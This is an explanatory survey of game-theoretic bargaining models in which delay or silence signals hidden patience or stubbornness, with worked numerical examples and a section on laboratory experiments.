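The main weakness of these models is the rule that a party cannot improve its offer while the other side is silent. In the running example, the impatient type would have accepted, so as soon as the silence begins, the uninformed party can conclude that it faces the patient type. Both would gain by settling immediately on the terms they expect to reach 3.5 years later. The patient type would get 67% instead of the equivalent of 56%, and the uninformed party 33% instead of 24%.

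The silence works as a signal only if neither party can end it early. Otherwise, the impatient type would also refuse the opening offer, and a refusal would no longer prove anything. Ausubel and colleagues emphasize that the rule also binds the silent party, even though it knows that both sides would prefer to reopen talks.

In *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs*, Cramton (1991) concedes that the rule introduces "unreasonable commitments" but defends it on grounds of reputation. A seller who improves an offer before hearing back may look weak and encourage the buyer to hold out for more. This is a plausible reason to stand firm, and negotiators often do avoid bidding against themselves. But Cramton acknowledges that reputation arguments can justify a vast number of other equilibria, so the defense doesn't explain why the silence should last exactly as long as the formula requires.

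This objection applies less to the opening silence in Cramton's 1992 model, which either side may break at any time. A party that speaks early reveals that it has a lot to gain. The model therefore needs no rule to keep the traders quiet at that stage, although what they expect to get by speaking still depends on the rule that applies afterwards.

Other models suggest that delay depends heavily on who can make an offer and when. In *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers*, Perry and Reny (1993) let both players choose when to make offers in Rubinstein's original game, where nobody has private information. Agreement is efficient if players can react almost instantly, but some delay is possible if they react slowly. Being free to choose when to make offers is therefore not enough to produce long delays between players who can respond quickly.

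A closer parallel comes from the job market, where workers may use education to show employers that they are able. Swinkels (1999), in *Education Signalling with Preemptive Offers*, let firms make private job offers before workers had finished studying. When education did not make workers more productive, wasteful education disappeared. Once a worker has begun to signal by studying, an employer has a reason to make an offer before the worker finishes. A single bargaining opponent differs from competing employers, but creates a similar difficulty for a bargainer who signals patience by waiting.

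The uninformed party might also leave. In the running example, if it could get 25% of the pie from someone else, it would wait through at most 2.9 years of silence, which is too short to deter the impatient type from bluffing. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren studied a seller who can stop negotiating and sell elsewhere. Buyers with high valuations no longer all accept the first offer in that model, and having the alternative can leave the seller worse off.

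Even with the rule in place, the outcome depends on how each side interprets silence. Cramton describes the 1992 equilibrium as one of a continuum and presents it as one way rational traders might behave. One of its reasonable features is that a seller who looks weak after mistakenly making an offer too early can correct the impression by waiting longer before the next one. By contrast, under Rubinstein's belief restrictions, a party that has convinced the other side it is weak cannot change that belief.

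Cramton acknowledges that whether actual negotiators behave like this is an empirical question. Strikes provide mixed evidence. In the standard signalling model, a firm endures a strike to show that it cannot pay much, and more than half of negotiations should involve a dispute. Ausubel and colleagues report that only 10 to 20% of contract negotiations lead to strikes. Adding a fixed cost of starting a strike can make the model fit any strike rate, but this makes the rate a poor test of the theory.

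The model also predicts that wages fall with the length of the strike. One American study found a decline of 3% per 100 days, and another found no significant relationship. Fong's *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* found effects of delay on eBay that are consistent with strategic signalling.

### Applying the argument to hidden patience

Delay causes a different loss when discount rates are private than when valuations are. In the house example, only the buyer with $10,000 to gain from trade waits, so the most valuable deals happen immediately. When discount rates are private, the total gains from trade are the same whether the bargainer is patient or impatient, so the patient type's silence delays the full amount.

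Delay can signal patience in some settings where it cannot signal valuation. Ausubel and colleagues describe a 1986 model by Perry in which valuations are private and each round costs a fixed sum. Delay then costs every buyer the same, so nobody can signal by waiting, and any trade happens in the first round. If the fixed cost itself is private, waiting can still distinguish a party that loses $1 a round from one that loses $4.

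Admati and Perry's uniqueness result does not automatically carry over to unknown discount factors. Abreu and colleagues point out that bargaining games have multiple perfect Bayesian equilibria when one player may have either of two discount factors. Given an opening offer of one third, 3.5 years is the shortest delay that fully distinguishes the patient type from the impatient one. A separate argument is needed to show that the parties would reach that outcome instead of, for example, agreeing immediately on terms between those of the two types.

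It is also unclear why discount rates should differ. Cramton's 1991 paper assumes a common rate because two parties with different rates could profit from a loan. In the running example, the patient type could lend to the uninformed party at 7% a year, and both would benefit. An impatient type would lose money on the same loan in present-value terms because it discounts at 20%. Willingness to lend would therefore reveal patience without delaying agreement.

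This objection is strongest when only money is at stake and both sides can borrow and lend freely. It is weaker when a party cannot borrow, or when delay causes harm that a loan does not remove, such as lost customers or continued confinement. In those cases, a long silence is more plausible as a signal of patience.

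## When either side might be stubborn

Admati and Perry's rule forbids improving an offer during a silence, and Cramton defended it on grounds of reputation. Other research builds reputation into the model itself. Each side thinks there is a small chance that the other is a stubborn type, who makes one demand, accepts anything at least as good, and refuses everything else forever. An ordinary bargainer can then gain by pretending to be stubborn.

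Stubborn types also help determine beliefs. In Rubinstein's 1985 model, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium because nothing determines what the uninformed party should conclude from an unexpected move. If every available demand might come from a stubborn type, none is completely unexpected, and Bayes' rule determines what to conclude from each one.

### A contest over who gives in first

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) studied the case where both sides may be stubborn and each knows the other's discount rate. Each side opens with a demand that a stubborn type might make. If the demands add up to more than the pie, each side waits for the other to give in.

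Neither side can usefully propose a compromise. A party that changes its demand reveals that it isn't stubborn, while its opponent still might be. That party would have to give in by some final date, because each refusal makes the opponent seem more likely to be stubborn. Just before that date, the opponent has no reason to compromise, so the party would do better to give in slightly earlier. The same argument then applies to the earlier date, and so on back to the present. When offers are frequent, changing a demand therefore amounts to conceding, whatever the exact procedure for making offers.

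Suppose both parties discount at 10% a year, and each demands 60% of the pie. Conceding gives a party 40% now, so it loses 4% of the pie per year by waiting. If the opponent concedes first, the party gets an extra 20% of the pie. It is willing to wait only if the opponent concedes at a rate of at least 0.2 a year, because 0.2 × 20% = 4%. In equilibrium, each side concedes at random at this rate, which makes the other indifferent between waiting and conceding.

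The longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. If that probability starts at 5%, it is 5% × e^(0.2t) after t years and reaches 100% after about 15 years. Half of these contests end within 1.7 years, but some last much longer even though each party knows how patient the other is, so a long standoff may reflect only doubt about whether the other party is stubborn.

Both parties must become certain that the other is stubborn at the same moment. If one became certain earlier, it would give in immediately. Its opponent would anticipate this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, which would upset the balance that kept both sides waiting.

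This requirement puts a greedier party at a disadvantage. If one party demands 70% instead of 60%, its concession rate falls to 0.1 a year, while its opponent's is 0.133. Its reputation for stubbornness grows more slowly, so it has to make up the difference by conceding at the outset with a probability of 53%. If it does not concede then, its opponent thinks it more likely to be stubborn. If each side's chance of being stubborn were one in ten thousand instead of 5%, the probability of conceding at the outset would be 90%.

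Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as stubbornness becomes very rare. If many different stubborn demands are possible, the parties divide the pie in inverse proportion to their discount rates, as in Rubinstein's 1982 model with rapid offers.

### Adding doubt about patience

Abreu and colleagues, in the version of their paper published in 2015, combine this contest with private information about patience. The informed party has one of two discount rates, and either side may be stubborn. The uninformed party opens by demanding a share a, and the informed party accepts or demands b. Write r for the informed party's discount rate and rU for the uninformed party's. The concession rates are

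Uninformed party: r(1 − a) / (a + b − 1)

Informed party: rU(1 − b) / (a + b − 1)

Each formula contains the *other* side's discount rate, because a party's concession rate has to compensate its opponent for waiting.

In the running example, suppose the uninformed party demands 60% of the pie and the informed party demands 70%, so the demands exceed the pie by 30%. The uninformed party has to concede at a rate of 0.267 a year to keep the impatient type indifferent, but at only 0.067 a year to keep the patient type indifferent. The informed party concedes at a rate of 0.1 a year.

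The contest has two phases. In the first, the uninformed party concedes at the higher rate, and only the impatient type of its opponent concedes, because the patient type strictly prefers to wait. The second phase begins once any impatient opponent would have conceded. The uninformed party then knows that its opponent is patient or stubborn, and it concedes at the lower rate.

Suppose the informed party is impatient with 90% probability. If nobody concedes at the outset, the first phase lasts ln(10)/0.1, or about 23 years. The whole contest lasts until the uninformed party is certain that its opponent is stubborn. That takes about 46 years if the initial chance of stubbornness is 1%, and 138 years if it is one in a million. Making stubbornness rarer lengthens only the second phase. As the initial chance of stubbornness approaches zero, the uninformed party spends almost the entire contest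 facing the patient type, even though that type was unlikely at the start.

(With discount rates thirty times as high, the 23 years would shrink to about nine months.)

The second phase therefore determines which party has the stronger position. In that phase the informed party concedes at 0.1 a year and the uninformed party at 0.067, so the informed party's reputation grows faster. When stubbornness is rare enough, the uninformed party gives in almost immediately and takes 30%. If the uninformed party had been sure that its opponent was impatient, it would have had the higher rate, 0.267 a year, and the informed party would have given in and taken 40%.

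The informed party could have asked for more than 70%. Against the patient type, the two concession rates are equal when

b = 1 − (rP/rU)(1 − a)

where rP is the patient type's discount rate. With a = 60%, the balanced demand is 80%. An informed party of either type can ask for slightly less than this and win, leaving the uninformed party with about 20%.

The uninformed party knows this, so it demands less at the start. In the example, if it demands a share a greater than one third, it ends up with only (1 − a)/2, which is less than one third. It therefore asks for one third, and both types accept. This is the Coasean outcome, and when stubbornness is very rare, it occurs whether the probability that the informed party is impatient is 10% or 99%.

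Rubinstein's 1985 solution is less favorable to the informed party than Abreu and colleagues' result. With rapid offers and equally likely types, the uninformed party keeps 40% in his solution and 33% in theirs. In their 2011 draft, they described their result as agreeing with Rubinstein's. In the published version, they instead note that an unlikely patient type does better than in his solution, and they attribute the sudden jump in payoffs near certainty to Gul and Sonnenschein's model.

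### How rare stubbornness has to be

The Coasean result holds in the limit as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero, and convergence to it can be extremely slow. In the earlier example, suppose that after hearing the demands of 60% and 70%, each side thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is stubborn, and the uninformed party still thinks there is a 90% chance that its opponent is impatient.

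Under the formula in the 2011 draft, the informed party is now the weaker side. It concedes at the outset with probability 68%, because the long first phase lets the uninformed party's reputation grow quickly. The uninformed party becomes the weaker side only if the chance of stubbornness is below one in a million. At one in a billion, the uninformed party concedes at the outset with probability 90%.

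When the types are equally likely, the uninformed party is the weaker side only if the chance of stubbornness is below about 1.6%. The limiting result is therefore a reasonable guide when the patient type is fairly common. If that type is unlikely, a small but realistic chance of stubbornness can reverse the prediction about who gives in.

Abreu and colleagues cite a 2005 paper on Coase's monopolist by Roman Inderst. He found that Coase's prediction still holds when the seller can build a reputation for stubbornness, unless the initial chance that the seller is stubborn is substantial.

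### Stubborn types that wait before speaking

So far, every stubborn type has stated its demand immediately. An informed party that stays silent therefore reveals that it isn't stubborn, which puts it in a losing position. This assumption prevents the patient type from using silence as a signal, so the absence of delay is not very surprising.

Abreu and colleagues then add stubborn informed types that wait different lengths of time before making a demand. The patient type can now stay silent for years and the other side will still think it might be stubborn when it makes a demand.

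The uninformed party keeps to its opening demand until the informed party speaks, because changing it first would reveal that it was not stubborn, while its opponent might still be. The model also assumes that stubborn informed types would respond to such a change with an extremely aggressive demand. Admati and Perry needed a rule to produce this behavior, whereas here it follows from self-interest, although the explanation rests partly on the assumed response. Abreu and colleagues adopt that assumption for convenience and conjecture that their results for cases where stubbornness is rare would hold without it.

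In the running example, suppose the two types are equally likely and stubbornness is extremely rare. The uninformed party now opens by demanding two thirds, which is what it would get from an opponent known to be impatient. The impatient type accepts immediately with about 87% probability. Otherwise it stays silent, as the patient type does. After about 4.6 years, the informed party demands 83%, and the uninformed party almost always gives in.

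The length of the silence follows from the impatient type's incentives. It can have a third of the pie now, so 83% must arrive late enough to be worth no more than a third today:

t = ln(0.833/0.333) / 0.2 ≈ 4.6 years

The same kind of calculation gave 3.5 years under Admati and Perry's rule. The wait is longer here because the patient type eventually gets 83% instead of 67%. An opening demand of two thirds is too high to defend against a patient opponent, whose balanced counter-demand is 1 − ½ × (1 − 2/3), or 83%.

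The next table shows how the outcome depends on the probability that the informed party is impatient. The figures come from applying the paper's formulas to the running example, assuming that stubbornness is extremely rare and possible demands are finely spaced.

| Probability of impatient type | Uninformed party's opening demand | Chance of a 4.6-year wait | Uninformed party's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
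| 30% | 33.3% | Almost none | 33.3% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 57% | 34.8% |
| 90% | 66.7% | 11% | 60.3% |
| 99% | 66.7% | 1% | 66.0% |

The uninformed party switches to the higher demand when the probability that its opponent is impatient exceeds about 48%. If that probability is 30%, it could still demand two thirds and get most impatient types to settle, but it would expect only 22% of the pie because it would have to wait so often.

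At 50%, separating the types raises the uninformed party's expected payoff by only 1.5 percentage points compared with the Coasean outcome, but the resulting delay destroys about 15% of the pie on average in present value. The impatient type bears most of this loss, getting 33% instead of 67%. The patient type's delayed share is worth 66% today, almost the same as before.

The gain from separation can be much larger when the types' discount rates are further apart. In one of the published paper's examples, the impatient type's discount rate is ten times the uninformed party's, and the patient type's is a tenth of the uninformed party's. If the uninformed party treated everyone as patient, it would get only 9% of the pie. If the two types are equally likely, it does far better by making a high demand and risking delay. When the types are closer together, delay is worth risking only if the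 impatient type is likely enough.

### Why some impatient types also wait

The equilibrium cannot be as simple as every impatient type settling early and only patient types waiting, because the patient type could then gain by pretending to be impatient.

Suppose the uninformed party believed that anyone who demanded 83% shortly before a certain date was impatient. Unless it gave in immediately, it would concede over time at the rate that compensates the impatient type for waiting. With an opening demand of two thirds, the impatient type loses 6.7% of the pie per year by waiting. The patient type loses only 1.7%, so it would gain about 5% of the pie for each year of the contest. The patient type would therefore make its demand slightly earlier than planned, pass for impatient, and hold out while its opponent conceded unusually fast.

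Abreu and colleagues call this "sneaking in". An impatient type has no similar reason to speak later, because after that date the uninformed party would concede only fast enough to make up for the patient type's loss of 1.7% a year. That is too slow to make waiting worthwhile for an impatient type.

In equilibrium, both types must therefore speak during some shared period. The uninformed party can't be sure which type it faces, so it concedes at the higher rate for only part of the contest. The mixture of types must give the patient type just enough advantage that it doesn't speak earlier or later. As stubbornness becomes rarer, this period shrinks to a moment, but both types still speak during it with substantial probability.

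In the running example, if the types are equally likely to begin with, about 12% of those who wait 4.6 years are impatient, so a long silence is strong but not conclusive evidence of patience. The bluffing also lowers the uninformed party's expected share of the pie to 34.8%, from the 38.6% it would expect with the same demands and complete separation.

### Payoffs near certainty

If stubborn types always speak immediately and are rare enough, the uninformed party's share still drops from two thirds to one third as soon as there is a 1% chance that its opponent is patient. If stubborn types can wait, the uninformed party gets 66.0% at the same 1% chance. A 1% chance of patience then creates only about a 1% chance of a long delay, so the expected payoff barely changes.

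Abreu and colleagues emphasize that payoffs in this version are continuous in the initial probabilities. In the running example, this is true of the uninformed party's payoff, but the impatient type's payoff drops from 67% to 33% when the probability of impatience passes 48%. At 48%, the uninformed party is indifferent between the two opening demands, while the impatient type strongly prefers the lower one. A small change in the uninformed party's belief can therefore determine whether the parties settle immediately or risk a standoff of several years.

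### Private costs can cause delay differently

*Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) studies a seller whose production cost is private. Delay can occur even though both sides have the same known discount rate and every stubborn type states its demand immediately.

Suppose a component is worth $100 to a buyer and costs the seller either $20 or $60 to make. If the buyer knew the cost, they would split the gain equally, at a price of $60 if the cost is $20 and $80 if it is $60. If the buyer does not know the cost, it can offer $80, which both types of seller accept, or try $60.

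A seller with a cost of $60 would earn nothing by accepting $60, so it loses nothing by waiting. It can hold out indefinitely and demands the whole $100. The buyer eventually gives in, after a delay long enough to deter a low-cost seller from making the same demand. The low-cost seller can earn $40 now by accepting $60, or $80 later by holding out for $100, so the delay must halve the value of the later deal. At a 10% discount rate, that is equivalent to a fixed wait of about 6.9 years.

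With the lower offer, the buyer gains $40 if the seller is low-cost and nothing if the seller is high-cost. With an offer of $80, it gains $20 from either type. The buyer therefore makes the lower offer only when the probability that the seller is low-cost exceeds 50%.

The two costs also have to be far enough apart. If they were $50 and $60, an offer of $60 would be much less than the $75 the $50 seller could get if the buyer knew its cost. That seller could demand nearly $90, and the buyer would give in almost immediately. The buyer would do better by offering $80. In general, Pei and Vairo find that delay requires the cost difference to exceed half the gain from trading with the high-cost seller, and half that gain is $20 in this example.

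These conditions resemble those for delay when patience is private, where the weaker type must also be likely enough and the types different enough. But the cause of delay is different. A price of $60 removes the high-cost seller's reason to concede, whereas no offer can do this to a patient bargainer, who still prefers a positive share now to waiting forever. If every stubborn type speaks immediately, the buyer can use its offer to separate sellers by cost but not by patience.

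In Pei and Vairo's main model, the seller chooses privately whether to adopt the cheaper technology before bargaining. Suppose adopting it costs $30 and saves $40, so adoption would be efficient. If the buyer always offered $80, the seller would keep the $40 saving and would adopt. But a buyer who expected adoption would offer $60, which reduces the seller's benefit from adopting to $20. In equilibrium, the seller adopts only half the time, and the buyer sometimes makes the low offer that leads to delay.

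### Which stubborn types to assume

These predictions all depend on which stubborn types the parties consider possible. An MIT paper on reputational bargaining describes an extreme case, studied by Roger Myerson, in which only one player might be stubborn and its stubborn version always demands a particular share, say 80%. When both players are patient, the player who might be stubborn gets at least about 80%, regardless of which one is more patient.

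Abreu and Gul avoid this by allowing many demands on both sides. Players can then choose which stubborn type to imitate, and a player who makes a very greedy demand is in a weak position. Relative patience matters again, and adding more fixed demands does not change the result, so the choice of types seems less arbitrary.

That reassurance applies when both sides' discount rates are known. When the rates are private, the outcome also depends on whether stubborn types can wait before speaking, so a wide range of demands is not enough. The same two discount rates can lead to immediate agreement or to a wait of 4.6 years. The version with waiting seems better for studying silence, since the other version's assumptions make silence self-defeating. But it leaves out some plausible kinds of stubbornness, such as that of a bargainer who lowers its demand on a fixed schedule, whatever the other side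 does. Abreu and colleagues leave open whether a broader range of types would benefit either player.

Private costs raise a similar problem. Pei and Vairo assume that some stubborn sellers demand the buyer's entire gain. They report that Jack Fanning, also in 2023, found no delay in a model that excluded such sellers and allowed a rich set of possible valuations. Pei and Vairo argue that a seller should be able to build a reputation for any fixed demand, including the most extreme one. This defense is reasonable, but by the same logic a bargainer should be able to build a reputation for staying silent before making a demand, which their model does not allow.

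Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, found that laboratory subjects imitate stubborn types that experimenters introduce, though the subjects also seem to include types that the experimenters did not introduce. Knowing what kinds of stubbornness bargainers expect from each other would therefore help predict how long a standoff will last. A union that says nothing for six months can gain a reputation for toughness only if management thinks a truly stubborn union might behave that way.

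## Other ways to learn or show patience, and limits on waiting as a signal

A bargainer who stays silent delays the whole deal, but in the many negotiations that cover several issues, a bargainer can settle some and postpone the rest. In 1996 Mehmet Bac and Horst Raff modeled two parties bargaining over two issues, where one party's discount factor is private. The patient type shows its patience by offering to settle only one issue and postpone the other, because an impatient type loses more from the postponement.

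### Settling one issue first

Busch and Horstmann (1997), in *A comment on issue-by-issue negotiations*, argued that a partial offer has no special power to reveal patience. Under Bac and Raff's assumptions about discount factors, the patient type would signal even if every offer had to cover both issues. It prefers the partial offer only because it can benefit from the first issue as soon as the parties agree on it. They also found that both of the original theorems were incorrect as stated, but they were able to correct the one about signalling.

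A partial offer can reduce the loss from delay when the parties can delay only by fixed amounts. Suppose a year's delay reduces the value of a settlement by 75% for the impatient type and 10% for the patient type. As before, the informed party gets one third of the pie if known to be impatient and two thirds if known to be patient. If the parties can meet only once a year, the patient type can prove itself by postponing the whole settlement until next year, which is worth 60% of the pie today. An impatient type that copied it would get the equivalent of only 17%, compared with 33% from settling now. Six months would have been enough to deter copying, so half of the delay is wasted.

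Now suppose one issue makes up a third of the pie. The patient type can settle it today on its own terms and leave the rest for a year. An impatient type that did the same would get exactly one third, which it could have had anyway, so the signal still works. The patient type's payoff rises to 62.2%.

If the patient type can choose how long to wait, it does even better by staying silent about everything for six months. This also limits an imitator to one third, and it leaves the patient type with 63.2%. *A note on efficient signaling of bargaining power* (Bac, 2000) reaches the same conclusion in a model that allows both methods: when the issues are perfect substitutes, the best signal is a pure delay followed by an offer on the whole pie. In the example, splitting the deal gives the patient type part of the pie too early to separate the types and the rest later than necessary.

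When a good is used up over time, a buyer may be able to signal patience by bidding for only part of it. *Signaling bargaining power* (Bac 2000) models such partial bids. For example, a patient factory owner buying 100 tons of fuel might plan to burn 40 tons this year and keep 60 for the next, while an impatient owner would burn 70 tons this year. The patient owner loses nothing by bidding for just 40 tons, because the rest would have sat in storage, but an impatient owner who made the same bid would run short. Bac found that a partial bid can be a costless signal when the strong buyer prefers to consume more slowly than the weak one. For a durable good, signalling involves pure delay if the discount factor is high.

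Many agreements take effect only when the parties have settled every issue, so settling one issue early brings no early payoff. Even so, in Busch and Horstmann (1999), *Signaling via an agenda in multi-issue bargaining with incomplete information*, the agenda can convey information that package offers cannot. In a related model in Busch and Horstmann (1999), *The Game of Negotiations*, where the private information is a valuation, the informed party signals by making a binding concession on the first issue, which limits what it can get overall. If the issues are worth $70 and $30, and it takes only $25 of the first, it can get at most $55 in total. A concession on a small issue would not limit the total enough, so the large issue has to come first.

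In the same model, if each agreement takes effect immediately, the parties start with the "easy" issue, whose value both sides know. A concession there can still change the uninformed party's beliefs before the parties reach the hard issue. Many negotiators also advise starting with the easy issue, but this advice does not fully apply to hidden patience, because a private discount rate affects every issue and so none is easy in this sense.

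A one-issue offer is also ambiguous evidence about a bargainer's patience. *All in good time* gives an unrelated reason to negotiate issue by issue, which is to keep a difficult issue from delaying an easier one.

### When the uninformed party investigates

The uninformed party can look for evidence itself, for example by ordering a credit report or, if its opponent is an AI agent, by inspecting the agent's instructions. Li adds this possibility to Rubinstein's 1985 model. When it is the uninformed party's turn to make an offer, it can instead pause bargaining for a round and receive a report on its opponent's type. The report is free apart from the delay, and it is sometimes wrong. Li's example is a district attorney who puts off a plea deal, hoping that new clues will turn up.

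In the running example, with one-year rounds and equally likely types, suppose the report is right 80% of the time. The uninformed party can expect 41.2% of the pie if it makes an offer now. If it waits and the report indicates impatience, the probability that it faces the impatient type rises to 80%, and the uninformed party can expect 59.5%. If the report indicates patience, that probability falls to 20%, and the uninformed party offers the patient type's terms and keeps 35.0%. The average is 47.3%, which is worth 42.8% today, so the uninformed party waits. Waiting another year for a second report would not be worthwhile.

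Here both types wait a year, so the delay reveals nothing about the informed party. The inquiry lowers even the patient type's expected payoff, from 59.7% to 57.8%, because that type has to wait for the report and one report in five is wrong. The impatient type's expected payoff falls from 51.4% to 35.4%.

Li shows that all inquiry takes place before the first offer. If the types respond differently to an offer, their responses reveal which type is which. If both types refuse, the uninformed party has learned nothing, and any report worth waiting for now would have been worth waiting for earlier. Contradictory reports cancel out, so the inquiry has a small chance of lasting a long time.

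A party that is already nearly certain of the other's type does not investigate. Li derives exact conditions for the case where the uninformed party and the impatient type have the same discount factor. If the patient type's discount factor is 0.95, investigating can be worthwhile only if their shared factor is between about 0.54 and 0.94. Above that range, the types are too similar for the answer to matter much, and below it, waiting loses too much value. If the shared factor is 0.82, investigating can be worthwhile only if the investigation's report is right more than 69% of the time.

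With fixed costs per round, even a very inaccurate report can be valuable. In the earlier $100 example, the uninformed party's expected payoff jumps from about $2 to about $98 when the probability of the impatient type reaches two thirds. Just below that threshold, a report that is right 51% of the time has about an even chance of pushing the party's belief over it. One such report therefore raises the party's expected payoff to about $48, after the $2 cost of waiting. Such a large gain from so little information is a reason to be suspicious of the jump.

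This delay can survive rapid offers, because making offers faster doesn't make the report arrive sooner. Li notes that reports must arrive often enough to be worth waiting for, and suggests that the delay would vanish in models of private valuations when offers are frequent. In the running example, with nearly instant offers, the uninformed party could get 40% now or an average of 45.2% once it had the report, so it would wait up to about 15 months for the report.

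That calculation relies on Rubinstein's solution. In the Coasean outcome that Abreu and colleagues derive, the uninformed party gets one third of the pie whether the probability of impatience is 20% or 80%. A fallible report would then be worthless, so nobody would wait for it.

### When it is better not to find out

A seller could also sort buyers by patience by charging less for later delivery. Burkett and Woodward (2024), in *Intertemporal Allocation with Unknown Discounting*, studied a seller who knows neither the buyer's valuation nor discount factor, but can commit to a schedule of prices and delivery dates. They found conditions under which the seller should ignore patience and offer a single price for immediate delivery. One is that more patient buyers tend to value the good more.

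Suppose half of all buyers are impatient and lose 20% of the good's value if it arrives a year late, while the rest are patient and lose 5%. As in the paper, nobody discounts money. If impatient buyers value the good at $150 and patient buyers at $100, the seller can charge $95 for delivery next year and $125 for delivery today. The patient buyers wait and the impatient ones buy today, so the seller earns an average of $110 per buyer, compared with $100 at the best single price of $100.

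If the valuations are reversed, the later, cheaper option would attract the buyers willing to pay the most, so the seller does best by charging everyone $100 today. Nobody waits, and the seller learns nothing from its sales about who is patient. Burkett and Woodward point out that this ignorance can sustain itself, because a seller who never tests patience doesn't collect the data that might justify testing it. A lack of delays that reveal patience is therefore weak evidence that a market's buyers are equally patient.

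### When someone can walk away

In the house example used for Admati and Perry's model, a buyer with the lower valuation stays silent for 5.9 years and then pays $105,000, giving the seller a $5,000 gain. If the seller can get $103,000 from someone else at any time, it will not wait more than 5.1 years for that gain, because it can gain $3,000 today.

A buyer with the higher valuation would copy such a short silence, because the later deal would be worth $27,000 to it today, compared with $25,000 from accepting the opening price. This is how the seller's option to leave hurts the seller in Wickelgren's model. In the example, the alternative pays less than either price the seller would get from this buyer, but it still does harm because the seller cannot promise not to use it.

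An outside option is more helpful when the standoff comes from feigned stubbornness, because it discourages the pretense. In the earlier contest where both parties demand 60% of the pie, conceding brings 40%. If each party can get 45% elsewhere, one that becomes convinced its opponent is stubborn will leave instead of conceding, so imitating the stubborn type drives the opponent away.

Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, proved that when leaving is better than accepting the stubborn demand, the unique perfect Bayesian equilibrium has each party reveal as soon as possible that it is not stubborn. A similar result holds if only one party has an outside option, or if the option becomes available only later. An option worth 35% would not have this effect if a party could get 40% by conceding, since it would rather concede than leave.

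The experiment in *The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types* (2022) gave this prediction partial support. Outside options reduced imitation of stubborn types and led to prompt agreements, but only when subjects shared a view of which demands counted as stubborn. Subjects also walked away too often, so outcomes were no more efficient overall than without the options. The paper attributes these exits to a concern for fairness, which may lead a bargainer who finds a 45% share insulting to leave even when nothing better is available.

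A deadline can have a similar effect. In *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, Ozyurt (2015) found that letting one party set a deadline makes the deal unique and efficient, and shifts bargaining power toward that party. But options to leave do not always speed up agreement. In a model by Dongkyu Chang, the seller knows neither the buyer's valuation nor the value of the buyer's outside option, and this combined uncertainty causes delay. Some delay remains even in the bargaining procedure that is best for the seller.

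### When impatience helps a buyer

All of these signals are useful only if a bargainer gains by seeming patient. *The Role of Discounting in Bargaining with Private Information* (Dilmé, 2023) describes a setting in which a buyer gains by actually being less patient. The seller makes all the offers, up to a fixed deadline. The buyer's valuation is private, but both discount rates are known.

Suppose the seller's cost is zero, the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the seller discounts at 10% a year, and the deadline is two years away. The price opens at $40.94 whatever the buyer's discount rate, and then falls continuously. Dilmé's formulas give the following results for a patient and an impatient buyer.

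| | Buyer discounts at 5% | Buyer discounts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Price at the deadline | $36.26 | $25.19 |
| Present value to a buyer who values the good at $80 | $39.7 | $40.2 |
| Present value to a buyer who values the good at $40 | $3.4 | $9.9 |
| Seller's expected payoff | $20.5 | $20.5 |

Two equations explain the result. Write v for the highest valuation that a buyer who has not yet bought could have, p for the current price, rS and rB for the seller's and buyer's discount rates, and τ for the time left before the deadline. In the example,

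p = ½v·e^(-rS·τ)

rate at which the price falls = rB(v − p)

Under the second equation, a buyer with valuation v is indifferent between buying now and waiting a moment longer. A more impatient buyer needs a faster price cut to be willing to wait, so a refusal is stronger evidence of a low valuation, and the seller lowers the price sooner.

The first equation adds a feedback loop. When more time is left, the seller has more opportunities to cut the price later, so the most it can charge a buyer with a given valuation is lower. An impatient buyer trades earlier and therefore pays a lower price. The lower price widens the gap between v and p, so the buyer loses more by waiting, and the price must fall even faster. Together, these effects more than offset the buyer's higher cost of delay.

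Dilmé proves that every buyer gains in this way if a seller making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer would always charge enough to cover the cost of serving the highest-valuation buyer who might still be in the market. That condition can fail when buyers who value the good more also cost more to serve, as when a client knows that its legal case is unusually difficult. The seller may then lose money on its early sales, and greater impatience can hurt buyers with high valuations.

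This is consistent with the models of hidden patience. Patience helps a party that can make counter-offers, whereas Dilmé's buyer can only accept or wait. The inference from a refusal also differs, because a seller who knows that the buyer is impatient can explain a refusal only by a low valuation, which is what the buyer wants the seller to believe. If the valuation is known and patience is hidden, a refusal is evidence of patience instead.

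Thomas (2010), in *Equilibrium Behavior in a Model of Multilateral Negotiations*, found another case in which patience can weaken a buyer, where the buyer collects price offers from several sellers and cannot commit to not haggling afterwards.

If both the valuation and the discount rate were private, a case Dilmé does not analyze, a buyer in Dilmé's setting might even want to hide its patience. Suppose a buyer values the good at $40 and discounts at 5%, but the seller wrongly believes the rate is 20%. The price would fall to $25.19 by the deadline, and the buyer's gain would be worth $13.4 today, about four times what it would get if the seller knew the true rate. The seller might realize that the buyer is pretending, but whether a bargainer should try to look patient still depends on who makes the offers and what else the other side doesn't know.

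## Laboratory experiments on patience and delay

Waiting can work as a signal only if real bargainers give better terms to opponents they think are patient, take a long wait as a sign of strength, and sometimes wait because of how it will look. Experimenters have mostly studied these behaviors separately, and the evidence is strongest that visible patience brings better terms.

### Whether visible patience brings better terms

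In most bargaining experiments, when a player refuses an offer, the experimenter shrinks the sum on the table, say from $10 to $6. The experimenter pays everyone at the end of the session, so nobody waits for money. This method controls the discount factor exactly, but it doesn't show whether people's own patience affects how they bargain.

In *Time Preferences*, Manzini (2001) used real delays. Subjects first made choices that showed how much they discounted later payments, and then bargained. *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) describes the game as having two rounds, with an agreement in the first paid out the next day and an agreement in the second paid out a month later. The proposer learned the responder's measured discount factor before making an offer.

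In theory, a responder who refuses the opening offer gets to make the last one, and can demand nearly everything because the other player would otherwise get nothing. Refusing is therefore worth nearly the whole sum a month late, so the share of the sum offered at the start should equal the responder's discount factor. A responder with a discount factor of 0.9 should get 90%, and one with 0.7 should get 70%.

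The opening offers were almost uncorrelated with the discount factors. Manzini's subjects cared about when they received money, but this didn't affect how they bargained. When Manzini used the conventional method and imposed a monetary cost of delay, it did affect their behavior.

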